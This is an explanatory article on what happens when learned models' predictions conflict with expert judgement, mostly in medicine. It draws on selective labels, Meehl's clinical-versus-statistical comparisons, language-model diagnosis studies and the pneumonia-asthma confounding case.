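# When data contradict expert judgement: how learned models should handle the conflict

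## What does it mean for data to contradict an expert?

A learned model is a computer system whose predictions come mainly from patterns fitted to data rather than from rules that people wrote. Hospitals use such models to read scans and flag patients in danger, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will come back for trial, and lenders use them to estimate whether a borrower will repay. Trained people used to make these judgements without models, and mostly they still make the final decision. A model's prediction can therefore contradict what the doctor, judge or loan officer firmly believes. The expert may have missed something in the data, or may know something the data don't contain. It is hard to tell which is the case, and people usually have to do so before anyone knows the outcome.

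Breast screening in Scotland provides a simple example. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the UK, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. The radiologists who read the scan of a woman named Barbara did not spot a cancer, but Mia, a learned model on trial at the same health service, flagged one. The Scottish magazine Holyrood describes Mia as a deep-learning tool, trained on large sets of mammograms, that gives each scan a risk score and marks areas that may need a closer look. Barbara did have a 6 mm tumour. The BBC's *NHS AI test spots tiny cancers missed by doctors* reports that, because it was found so early, she needed an operation but only five days of radiotherapy.

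### The vocabulary

We know who was right about Barbara because there was a tumour to operate on. The tumour is the *reference standard*, meaning whatever people treat as the correct answer when they score a model or an expert. Often the ideal reference standard is missing from the records, so the people who build a model use a *proxy*, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters. For example, a hospital's database records what each patient's care cost but not how ill each patient was, so a model meant to find the sickest patients may end up predicting spending.

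A *prior* is what someone believes before seeing the data, written as a probability distribution or as a constraint. If health surveys have established how common a disease is, a statistician can build that figure into the model and rule out any answer that conflicts with it.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients given a 20% risk of a disease, for example, about 20% should turn out to have it. Two models can both be calibrated and still give the same patient very different risks. Suppose that 10 of 100 invented intensive-care patients die. Half of the 100 are old and half have low blood pressure, with 25 patients in each of the four combinations. Nine of the 50 old patients die and one of the 50 younger ones; nine of the 50 with low blood pressure die and one of the 50 with normal pressure. A model that uses only age gives risks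 of 18% and 2%, and so does a model that uses only blood pressure. Both are perfectly calibrated and equally good at distinguishing patients who die from those who survive, yet an old patient with normal blood pressure gets 18% from the first and 2% from the second. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) collects real pairs of models with this property. A clinician can therefore reject a calibrated model's estimate for a particular patient without disputing the model's calibration.

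An expert's reason for disagreeing with a model will often be *private information*, which is what the expert can observe about a case and the model cannot. Adam Hart, an emergency department nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was treating a newly arrived woman whom the hospital's computer system had flagged for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The protocol called for intravenous fluids at once, but Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, and the fluid could end up in her lungs. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that the charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway and he refused, until a doctor who had overheard them ordered dopamine instead, to raise her blood pressure without adding volume. Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025) reports that she got a slow infusion of fluids.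 It is unclear from either account whether the alert came from a learned model or from fixed rules. Her kidney disease may also have been in her records, in which case it was private information only if the alert system did not receive it. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at Berkeley, gave Scientific American subtler examples, such as how patients answer questions and how they walk.

Hart wanted to *override* the alert, meaning to set it aside. If the charge nurse's order had stood, the system would have *overruled* him, because its output would have prevailed over his judgement. A system *defers* when it leaves a case to the person, for instance by withholding its output on a patient unlike those in its training data. Hospitals differ in who may override. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* describes an oncology nurse who was sure that a sepsis alert had not accounted for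 her patient's leukaemia, and who needed a physician's approval to set it aside. These terms are not standard. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) uses "defers" for a clinician who adopts the machine's answer and "overrules" for one who rejects it.

### Four kinds of conflict

People use the word "disagreement" for at least four different things.

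- A learned pattern contradicts domain knowledge. One model gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma.
- A prediction for one case differs from the expert's. Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a 68-year-old whose physician suspects a stomach problem and recommends outpatient follow-up, while the hospital's system puts a high probability on a cardiac event.
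- The expert's own judgement is the reference standard. In *Standard-of-care vs. machine learning-recommended discharge destinations for geriatric surgical inpatients*, a model's recommendation about where a patient should go after surgery counted as correct if it matched the geriatricians' recommendation.
- The model and the expert are answering different questions. The alert in Henderson concerned whether the woman had sepsis, and Hart's objection concerned whether she should get fluids.

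The conflict over the 68-year-old is the most straightforward, because the patient either has a cardiac event or doesn't, and in principle one can wait and see. (In practice one shouldn't, which is why the physician needs a way to decide beforehand.)

A conflict over a pattern is harder to pin down. Many people who build risk scores hold that an input can be useful without any causal link to the outcome, a view that *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* sets out at its start. On that view, a pattern shouldn't be rejected just because it makes no medical sense. But the pattern may be real in the records, and the doctor may still be right that acting on it would be dangerous.

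When an expert's judgement is the reference standard, every disagreement counts as the model's error, even when the model is right. Developers can reduce this problem by using a panel's judgement as the standard instead. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2018), a group of doctors discussed each image until they agreed on a grade. A single doctor's grade can then be marked wrong, but the panel's grade is still treated as correct.

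A model and an expert can seem to disagree when they are in fact answering different questions, which is easy to overlook. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) explains how this happens. The data behind a prediction model usually mix treated and untreated patients. If the developers ignore the treatments, the model estimates each patient's risk "under current care", meaning under whatever doctors were doing when the hospital collected the data. A clinician deciding on treatment wants to know what would happen to this patient if she got more or less care than such patients usually get. A low risk under current care is no evidence that the care is unnecessary. Both answers can be correct, in which case they don't contradict each other, but it would still be a mistake to use the model's estimate to decide on treatment.

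### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Waiting will show whether the expert was right only if someone records the outcome, and the expert's decision often determines whether anyone does. In a hypothetical example, a hospital has 1,000 patients who might have some disease, and its doctors test 100 of them with a test that is always correct. Researchers later run a model over all 1,000 records.

| | Doctor ordered the test | Doctor did not order the test |
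|---|---|---|
| Model gives a high risk (would test) | 60 patients: 24 positive, 36 negative | 90 patients: no result |
| Model gives a low risk (would not test) | 40 patients: 2 positive, 38 negative | 810 patients: no result |

Data have *selective labels* when they contain outcomes only for the cases that an earlier human decision let through. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits the term to Lakkaraju and colleagues' 2017 work and describes meeting the problem when he advised a microlender. The repayment record showed who was right when a loan officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, but there was no record to check when the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved.

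The hospital is in the same position. It has test results for the 40 patients whom doctors tested although the model gave them a low risk, but not for the 90 whom doctors left untested although the model gave them a high risk. Nothing in the record shows what testing those 90 would have found. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023) point out in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* that, without further assumptions, all of the untested patients could have the disease, or none of them could.

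Because of this gap, the thousand patient records do not show whether the doctors or the model would do better. Suppose a missed case and a needless test each count as one error. The doctors and the model make the same choice for the 60 and the 810, so those patients do not affect the comparison, though both may be wrong about them. Among the 40, the model would have missed 2 cases and the doctors ordered 38 needless tests, which puts the model 36 errors ahead. Among the 90, the model could be anywhere from 90 errors ahead to 90 behind. Overall, the model makes somewhere between 126 fewer errors than the doctors and 54 more.

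D'Amour, commenting on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, gives the general formula. Translated to the hospital, with ℓ for the cost of a missed case relative to the cost of a needless test, the width of the uncertain range is

(1 + ℓ) × P(doctor does not test, model would test).

Here ℓ is 1 and the probability is 90 in 1,000, so the width is 0.18. That is 180 errors per 1,000 patients, the distance from 126 fewer errors to 54 more.

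A prior can shrink the range. If surveys show that 5% of such patients have the disease, then 50 of these patients have it. The doctors found 26, so 24 cases remain among the untested, and at most 24 of the disputed 90 are ill. The model therefore makes between 6 and 54 more errors than the doctors. The hospital's records alone left this comparison open, and the survey figure settles it only for someone who thinks a missed case is no worse than a needless test. If a missed case is as bad as ten needless tests, and so counts as ten errors, the model's total lies anywhere from 192 below the doctors' to 72 above, so either could be better.

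Untested patients may not resemble tested patients with the same record, so filling the empty cells by assuming that they do can give wrong answers. Doctors choose whom to test partly on private information, such as how much pain a patient is in or how sick she looks (both examples are from Balachandar and colleagues), so a tested and an untested patient with identical records can differ in risk. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes the same point about judges and obtains exact answers only under assumptions that rule such cases out. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that the standard corrections for biased samples often fail here even without private information. This can happen when doctors never test a certain kind of patient, because the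 data then contain no test results from similar patients.

Barbara belonged in the right-hand column of such a table. Her radiologists had seen nothing on the scan, and without the trial her record would have looked like a healthy woman's, at least until the tumour grew.

### Why the useful disagreements are the hard ones

If a model agreed with a physician about every patient, it would be exactly as accurate as she is, so it can only add accuracy in cases where it contradicts her. Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* that this creates a dilemma, because a model must contradict physicians to outperform them, but physicians do not know how to use information that conflicts with what they already believe, even when it would lead them to the right answer.

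A model can be more accurate than a physician only if it sometimes contradicts her. Suppose the two answer a yes-or-no question and disagree in a share *d* of cases, and the model is right in a share *q* of those disagreements. Exactly one of them is right each time they disagree, so the model's advantage in accuracy is *dq* − *d*(1 − *q*), or *d*(2*q* − 1). A model that is five percentage points more accurate than the physician, and right in three quarters of their disagreements, must contradict her in one case out of ten.

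Among 1,000 patients, that means 100 disagreements, with the model right in 75 and the physician in 25. If she never defers to the model, the hospital gains nothing from it. If she always defers, she corrects 75 errors but loses 25 answers she had right, for a net gain of 50. If she could tell which disagreements the model had right, she would gain all 75 without losing any and outperform the model as well, but she doesn't know which those are.

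Marwaha and colleagues want algorithms that change physicians' minds when the physicians are wrong, and suggest structured protocols for the interaction. This is harder than it sounds, because a more persuasive display will also lead the expert to abandon some of the 25 answers she had right, unless it persuades more strongly when the model is correct. Practice alone does not seem to solve the problem either. Radiologists have used such tools in clinics since at least 2019, and they still face "moments of dissonance", according to a radiologist's talk abstract in Columbia University's *When clinical judgment and AI predictions point in different directions*.

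The arithmetic is incomplete. A model that never contradicts anyone can still save time, and one that outputs probabilities can refine a physician's estimate without reversing her decision. Pozzi and colleagues point out that agreement can also be dangerous, because when the physician and the system are both wrong, it only makes her more confident in the mistake.

### What will happen and what should be done

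All of this depends on there being a right answer. There was one to the question of whether Barbara had a tumour, but many questions about a patient's care don't have one in the same sense because, as Pozzi and Jongsma put it, medical decisions are "rarely about facts alone".

Pozzi and colleagues describe a hypothetical case. A 75-year-old with a history of gastrointestinal bleeding arrives short of breath, and a scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. A system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while an experienced physician, Dr. Parker, prefers no drugs and close monitoring. Both recommendations assume the same diagnosis. They may even follow from the same principle of caution, since the system's guards against clots and Dr. Parker's guards against bleeding.

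Suppose, using invented numbers, that both sides agree the clot will seriously harm 3% of such patients without treatment, and that the drugs would prevent this but cause serious bleeding in 4%. If the two harms are equally bad, monitoring is better. If harm from the clot is twice as bad, its 3% counts as 6 against 4 for bleeding, and the drugs are better. Enough well-recorded outcomes could correct the two percentages but not the judgement that one harm is twice as bad as the other, just as no amount of testing could reveal how many needless tests a missed case is worth.

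A dispute about treatment can involve facts as well as values. Whether the drugs would work in this patient is a factual question, though a harder one than whether she has a clot. Dr. Parker may also be relying on what she has seen of the patient, who is stable, and that is evidence too. If any record of outcomes, however complete, would change either side's answer, they disagree at least partly about facts. Otherwise, greater accuracy on the model's part is no reason to defer to it.

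When Dr. Parker and the system disagree about values, neither is the obvious authority. The patient in the example has had bad experiences with blood thinners and worries about bleeding again, which affects how bad a bleed would be. A physician who receives only a probability can still take that worry into account. *Decision Support in the Context of a Complex Decision Situation* (2020) treats a risk prediction this way, as one factor in a much larger decision. A recommendation is different, because someone had to choose a threshold to get from "3%" to "give the full dose", and in choosing it they had already decided how bad a clot is compared with a bleed.

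## Who is right more often, the expert or the formula?

When a dispute is about facts and someone has recorded the outcomes, one can count how often each side was right. Psychologists were doing this long before hospitals had learned models. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of about twenty studies that compared people's forecasts with a formula's. The forecasts included whether a prisoner would break parole and what grades a student would get. In all but one of the studies, the formula did at least as well as the people.

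The psychologist Daniel Kahneman retells one of these comparisons in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Fourteen university counsellors predicted the grades of first-year students. They interviewed each student for 45 minutes and also had school grades, several aptitude tests and a four-page personal statement. A formula that used only the school grades and one of the tests was more accurate than eleven of the fourteen counsellors.

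In this research, a "clinical" method is any in which people combine the evidence by thinking it over, alone or in discussion, and a "mechanical" method is one that combines it by a fixed procedure, such as an equation (Grove and Meehl, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996). A conference of ten specialists is therefore clinical, and a checklist that adds up points is mechanical.

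Grove and Meehl drew on 136 comparisons of expert judgement with formulas. The meta-analysis that followed, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that mechanical predictions, those made by formula, were about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians' predictions. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical method was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The two were roughly even in the remaining studies, around half of the total. Aegisdottir (2006) looked only at mental health practitioners and found a similar advantage for statistical methods, 13% in the most stringent set of studies.

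The formula is usually at least as accurate as the expert, though its average advantage is modest. When the two are equally accurate, the formula can still be preferable because anyone can rerun it and get the same answer. Aegisdottir points out that a clinician's impression is much harder to reproduce.

Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the evidence included an interview, even though interviews should give clinicians private information that helps them. This weakens the objection that the studies put clinicians at a disadvantage by withholding such information. The objection could still hold in medicine, since a physical examination may be more informative than an interview. The studies were also limited to outcomes that someone could record and score, which are the kind formulas predict best.

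### Why a formula can beat the expert it copies

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes calls such a model "proper" if its weights are the ones that best predict the outcome in the data. An "improper" model gets its weights some other way, such as by giving every input the same weight or copying the weights an expert seems to use. Dawes presents evidence that even improper models predict better than clinical intuition.

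To copy an expert's weights, researchers fit the formula to her past judgements and leave the outcomes out. The formula can then learn only what she already does. Dawes gives correlations with the true outcome, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, for several tasks, including these two:

| Task | The experts | Formula fitted to the experts' judgements | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
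| Is a psychiatric patient psychotic or neurotic? | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| How will the faculty later rate a graduate student? | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

The copies did slightly better than the originals, and equal weights did better than the copies. The admissions result probably understates the experts' accuracy, though, because its labels are selective. The committee had already turned away the applicants it thought weakest.

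The usual explanation for the copy's success is that it applies the same weights every time. Suppose that an expert's judgement *J* is the sum of what her own formula would give, *M*, and whatever else goes into it that day, *e*. She may be tired, or she may have just seen a patient who looked similar and died. If *e* is unrelated to both *M* and the outcome *Y*, then

corr(*J*, *Y*) = corr(*M*, *Y*) × corr(*J*, *M*).

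An expert's correlation with the outcome is her formula's correlation with the outcome multiplied by her own correlation with the formula. The last term is below 1 unless she follows her formula perfectly, so the formula must do better than she does. If the formula correlates 0.5 with the outcome and her judgements correlate 0.8 with the formula, her judgements correlate only 0.4 with the outcome.

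Equal weights work well for a different reason. Weights fitted to one sample partly reflect chance patterns in it, especially when it is small, and those patterns won't recur in new cases. In a passage that John D. Cook quotes on his website, Kahneman says that equal-weight formulas are often superior to fitted ones.

In *The surprising power of simple predictions*, Harford (2026) retells Dawes's example of a rule that predicts a couple is happy if they have sex more often than they argue. In a colleague's data, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of the 30 happy couples did the reverse, so the rule was right for 40 of 42 couples. Nobody compared the rule with a marriage counsellor's judgement, so the example shows only that a very crude rule can fit the evidence.

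Somebody still had to know to count sex and arguments, and that sex was a good sign and arguments a bad one. Much of an expert's knowledge can go into a formula this way. Kuncel (2013) similarly concludes from earlier reviews that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it into a decision.

Dawes's evidence is about predicting a number from other numbers. He also discusses using equal weights to decide which bullet the Denver police should carry, but there the weights represent values, such as how much people care about stopping a suspect compared with sparing bystanders.

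### Broken legs

The equation above depends on *e* being unrelated to the outcome. In Meehl's best-known example, the two are strongly related. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. It would be unreasonable to keep relying on the formula. A *broken-leg case* is one in which a rare, decisive fact outside the formula makes its prediction wrong.

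Fitting a better formula won't easily fix this, because very few professors in the data will have broken a leg on the day of a film. Other rare events would also keep someone at home, and there are too many to list. People can recognise such an event the first time they see it, which is the strongest reason to let them override a formula.

Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in *Science* in 1989 that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, or "broken legs", so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones.

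Relatively few false alarms can cancel the benefit of catching real exceptions. Suppose a formula answers a yes-or-no question for 1,000 people. Ten are broken-leg cases, which it gets wrong, and it gets about 80% of the rest right. An expert corrects all ten, but she also mistakes 40 ordinary cases for broken legs and reverses the formula's answers there too. The formula was right in about 32 of those and wrong in about 8, so these reversals lose her a net 24 correct answers. Even with the ten she corrected, she ends up with about 14 fewer correct answers than the formula alone.

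With 16 false alarms she would have just about broken even, so the kind of reason a clinician has for overriding the formula matters. A broken leg is an observable fact that plainly bears on whether someone will go out, and most people who knew about it would agree. A feeling that a patient is somehow different might also be a good reason, but a clinician can have that feeling about many patients.

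### When to trust an intuition

Kahneman spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition. Gary Klein, another psychologist, studied fire commanders who made good decisions within seconds, often without being able to explain them. In 2009 the two published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree*. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only when both the environment is regular enough for observable cues to predict what will happen and the expert has had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

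Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well, because burning buildings behave in regular ways and a commander soon finds out if he has misread one. Forecasting the distant political future meets neither. People can feel equally sure in either kind of environment, so the expert's confidence isn't one of the conditions.

In medicine, how soon experts learn of their mistakes depends on the specialty. An anaesthetist who gives the wrong dose usually sees the effect within minutes, but a radiologist who misses a tumour, as Barbara's did, may never hear about it.

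Prompt feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein cite the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was admired for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined patients by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, and his predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

Expert intuition is worth something when the two conditions hold, but a model may still be more accurate. A regular environment with well-recorded outcomes is also where a learned model can learn the most. In an irregular environment the cues are weak, but a formula can still do better than people because it uses them consistently. The expert is most likely to beat the model when she gets feedback that is missing from the data or notices cues that nobody has recorded.

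### Language models against physicians

The formulas in Meehl's review needed people to collect the evidence and turn it into numbers. A language model, a learned model trained on very large amounts of text, can read a doctor's notes as written and suggest a diagnosis.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 on the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston (*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, *Science*, April 2026). o1 and two experienced internists each listed up to five possible diagnoses from the record as it stood at three points: on arrival, when the emergency physician saw the patient, and on admission to a ward or to intensive care. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing which came from a model, and counted a list as correct if it contained the exact diagnosis or something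 very close.

| | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| With the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model was ahead at every point, but its lead was statistically significant only at the first two. On arrival, it was correct for 51 patients and Physician 1 was correct for 42. By admission, its lead over Physician 1 had shrunk to two patients. The blinding seems to have worked, because when asked to guess the source of each list, one scorer answered "can't tell" for 84% of them and the other for 94%. However, the two scorers gave the same score only 54% of the time.

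Doctors treating a patient with a blood clot in the lungs thought the medication was failing. Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study* reports that o1 correctly attributed the trouble to the patient's lupus.

The two internists had only the text of the record, so they lacked most of the private information that a doctor normally gets by seeing, questioning and examining the patient. They were not emergency physicians, and Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency departments often focus more on who needs treatment first and where to send people than on the exact diagnosis. All 76 patients were admitted to hospital, so the comparison left out perhaps the most worrying error, wrongly sending patients home.

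In another part of the study, the model's lead was much larger. On five written cases about how to manage a patient, an early version of o1 scored a median of 89%, against 34% for physicians with conventional resources. Answers were scored using a scheme that 25 physicians had agreed on, so the result means the model agreed with that panel more than other physicians did. On six older diagnostic cases, the gap of about 20 points between the model and the physicians could have been due to chance.

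These results are for o1, which is now far behind current models. Brodeur and colleagues posted a first version of the study in December 2024 as *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. By the time *Science* published it, with "superhuman" removed from the title, OpenAI had replaced o1 several times. Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to do as well or better, so the physicians' scores in the table should stay relevant longer than o1's.

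Dawes's formulas succeed because they are consistent, but a language model can give different answers to the same question, so consistency probably doesn't explain o1's success. A likelier explanation is that o1 has learned from far more medical text than any physician can read, which should help most with rare diseases.

### A test in which the doctor has to ask

In the emergency study, someone else had already decided what to ask and which tests to run. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, leaves those decisions to the doctor or model being evaluated, using 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or model starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests, each at a price, before committing to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplies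 the answers, and another grades the diagnosis.

Microsoft's own entry, MAI-DxO, is a set of instructions that makes a language model act out a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, and another looks for evidence against the leading one. In the 2025 version, it reached 85.5% in its most accurate setting, while the physicians, who practised in the US and the UK and had a median of 12 years' experience, averaged 20%. But Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the study had restricted the physicians' access to resources such as textbooks and colleagues, which doctors would normally consult about a case this strange.

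The peer-reviewed version, which *Science* published on 22 October 2026, partly answers the objection. Mediafax's *Microsoft a dezvoltat un AI care pune diagnostice pas cu pas* reports that generalist doctors scored about 22% without reference works and 36% with manuals and online resources. MAI-DxO scored 83.2%, according to the abstract quoted in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). The headline's "4 times" fits only the comparison with doctors who had no reference works, since MAI-DxO scored about 2.3 times as high as those who had them.

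The new version also has 325 cases from emergency patients admitted to a hospital, which are a better guide to ordinary practice than a journal's puzzling cases. MAI-DxO scored 80.3% on them, and the physicians scored 46.8%, more than they scored on the journal cases.

The doctors in the comparison were general practitioners and internists, each working alone. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that specialists or teams usually handle such complex cases, and none took part. The test therefore shows that the system beats a lone generalist at this exercise, but not how it would compare with the specialists or teams to whom the generalist would refer the patient.

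Most of the accuracy comes from the underlying model. UA.News and Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026) both report that GPT-5 with a short prompt scored 78.9% on the journal cases. Microsoft's panel added about four percentage points and cut the estimated cost of about $8,400 per case by about $3,000. It made almost no difference on the emergency cases. Weaker models gained much more from the panel, with Gemini 2.5 Flash rising from 46.4% to nearly 69%.

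The simulation may favor language models over doctors. When someone orders a test that the original patient never had, the model holding the case file makes up a plausible result, which another language model might find easier to interpret than a doctor would. In the 2025 version, physicians reviewed 508 of the answers and judged that none gave away the diagnosis, but language models could still have this subtler advantage. Microsoft plans to try the system in Boston on consenting patients who also receive their usual care, and to compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

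Other tests of language models have had less favorable results. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Arya Rao and colleagues in which the models were very accurate about the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possibilities beforehand. This is a weakness in the models, but it doesn't show that physicians would have made better lists. In the Boston study, scorers graded such lists, and o1's were better than the physicians'.

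### What an average cannot tell

A physician shouldn't necessarily defer to a model when they disagree, even if the model is right more often. Brodeur and colleagues also compared an early version of o1 with the older GPT-4 on 70 journal cases. The two did equally well on 48, o1 did better on 17, and GPT-4 did better on 5. Someone who always chose o1's answer would have picked the worse one in 5 of the 22 cases where the models' performance differed.

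For the physicians in Boston, we can't work out even this much from the published percentages. On arrival, o1 was correct for 51 of the 76 patients and Physician 1 for 42. o1 may have been correct for all 42 of those patients and nine more, in which case her list never contained a diagnosis that o1 had missed. At the other extreme, both may have been correct for only 17 patients, o1 alone for 34, and Physician 1 alone for 25. She would then have been right in 25 of their 59 disagreements, or 42%, and between them they would have had the correct diagnosis for every patient.

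## When does the expert know something the data hide?

A broken leg is a fact about one person, but an expert may also know something about the records as a whole, such as why one group of patients did so well. The best-known example comes from the 1990s, when American researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. Home treatment is much cheaper than hospital care and usually more comfortable for patients with mild pneumonia.

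Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, trained eight models on 9,847 hospital patients and tested them on another 4,352. About 11% of all these patients died, but fewer than 1.5% died among the 30% that each model rated safest.

One model in the project was a set of readable if-then rules. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that, under one of these rules, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but they didn't think the rule was a mistake. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

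But a hospital that used the rule to send low-risk patients home would have sent home the asthmatics, who were low-risk only because of the care they got in hospital.

### How a correct prediction becomes a harmful rule

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 pneumonia patients, and we somehow also know what would have happened if it had sent them all home. The numbers are invented.

| | Patients | Died with usual hospital care | Would have died at home |
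|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 100 | 5 | 25 |
| No asthma | 900 | 99 | 135 |

A model trained on this hospital's records predicts a 5% risk of death for asthmatics and 11% for everyone else. Both figures are correct. If the hospital then sends home every patient whose predicted risk is below 6%, it sends home all 100 asthmatics, and 25 of them die instead of 5. Sending home 100 of the other patients would have caused only about 4 more deaths. The rule selects the patients who benefit most from hospital care, because that care is why their predicted risk is low.

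This is *confounding by treatment*. Asthma and survival go together in the records because asthma led doctors to give a treatment that improved survival.

The usual test of a model wouldn't reveal the problem. Researchers test a model on patients whom they kept out of the training data, but those patients received the same kind of care, so the asthmatics among them do well too. A more accurate model would only estimate the 5% more precisely. The hospital needs the last column of the table, and its records don't contain it. (Unlike in the case of selective labels, the hospital recorded every outcome, but only under the treatment that each patient actually got.)

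If the hospital sent asthmatics home for a year, its new records would show that a quarter of them died. A model retrained on those records would rate asthma as very dangerous, but by then the rule would have caused 20 deaths.

### How good is the doctors' explanation?

The doctors' explanation is plausible, but it came from a project meeting, not a test. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls them saying that most asthmatics were "probably" admitted at once, possibly to intensive care. Neither of his accounts gives the share of asthmatics who went to intensive care or the death rate among those who stayed at home.

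He also mentions that people with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. This would partly support the model. If asthmatics arrive with milder pneumonia, they would keep some of their advantage even if the hospital sent them home.

A third explanation is possible because the 1997 study included only inpatients. If doctors admitted almost every asthmatic but only the sicker patients without asthma, the asthmatics in hospital would be less sick on average and would die less often, even if intensive care did nothing for them. The models used signs of severity such as breathing rate and blood tests, but those may not reflect everything a doctor sees.

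All three explanations could be true at once. The doctors were right that nobody should send asthmatics home because of this rule, but we don't know how much more dangerous it would have been for those patients to be at home.

When Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer kind of readable model to the 14,199 patients from the 1997 study, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. Caruana has since added heart disease to the list. He assumes that these patients also reach care faster and get more aggressive treatment. The doctors in the 1990s could explain the asthma rule only because somebody showed it to them. The rule-based model had not learned any rules about chest pain or heart disease, so they never had the chance to comment on those.

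### Was the rejected model much more accurate?

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, whose layers of adjustable weights are hard for people to interpret. If the rule-based model had learned the asthma pattern, the neural network almost certainly had too. The researchers knew ways to fix that, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received unusually aggressive care, for example, the network might have rated pregnancy as safe.

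They chose logistic regression instead, a linear model that converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone can see the weight it puts on asthma.

Caruana and colleagues report that on one dataset the neural network had an *AUC* of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to one who didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, so the gap is large, and people often cite the case as proof that readable models are much less accurate.

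The neural network's lead over logistic regression is less impressive than it looks. The figures match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which used a different set of 2,287 patients and counted severe complications as well as deaths. Logistic regression scored 0.828 there with 1,200 training patients but only 0.774 with 1,601. More data shouldn't make a model that much worse, and Cooper and colleagues suggest that the method of choosing its inputs may explain the drop. A rule-based model scored 0.851 on the same test patients, against 0.863 for the best neural network, and the difference was not statistically significant. On the larger set of inpatients, the neural network scored only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression.

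The researchers therefore gave up some accuracy for a model they could inspect, but probably much less than 0.86 against 0.77 suggests.

### Wrong data or the wrong question?

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, argue that the main problem in this case was that the model estimated survival with the usual inpatient care, while its users wanted to know about survival at home without it. In their view, later writers drew the wrong lesson, some by blaming machine learning and others by concluding that the data were distorted.

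The original researchers, Cooper and colleagues, wrote in 1997 that they had to assume that a patient who was very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. This assumption seems to fail for patients with asthma.

Caruana largely agrees with this account of the problem. Whether the model is correct depends on its use. In his slides *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) points out that the unedited model would suit a health insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die given the care they actually get.

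The two sides disagree about the remedy. If the asthma pattern is an isolated fault, an expert can correct it by hand, as Caruana and colleagues propose. But every patient's estimate has the same problem if the whole model predicts the wrong quantity. In the invented hospital, patients without asthma have an 11% risk on the ward and a 15% risk at home, but 11% does not look odd. An expert reading through the model will notice a pattern that points the wrong way, but will probably miss one that points the right way and is too weak.

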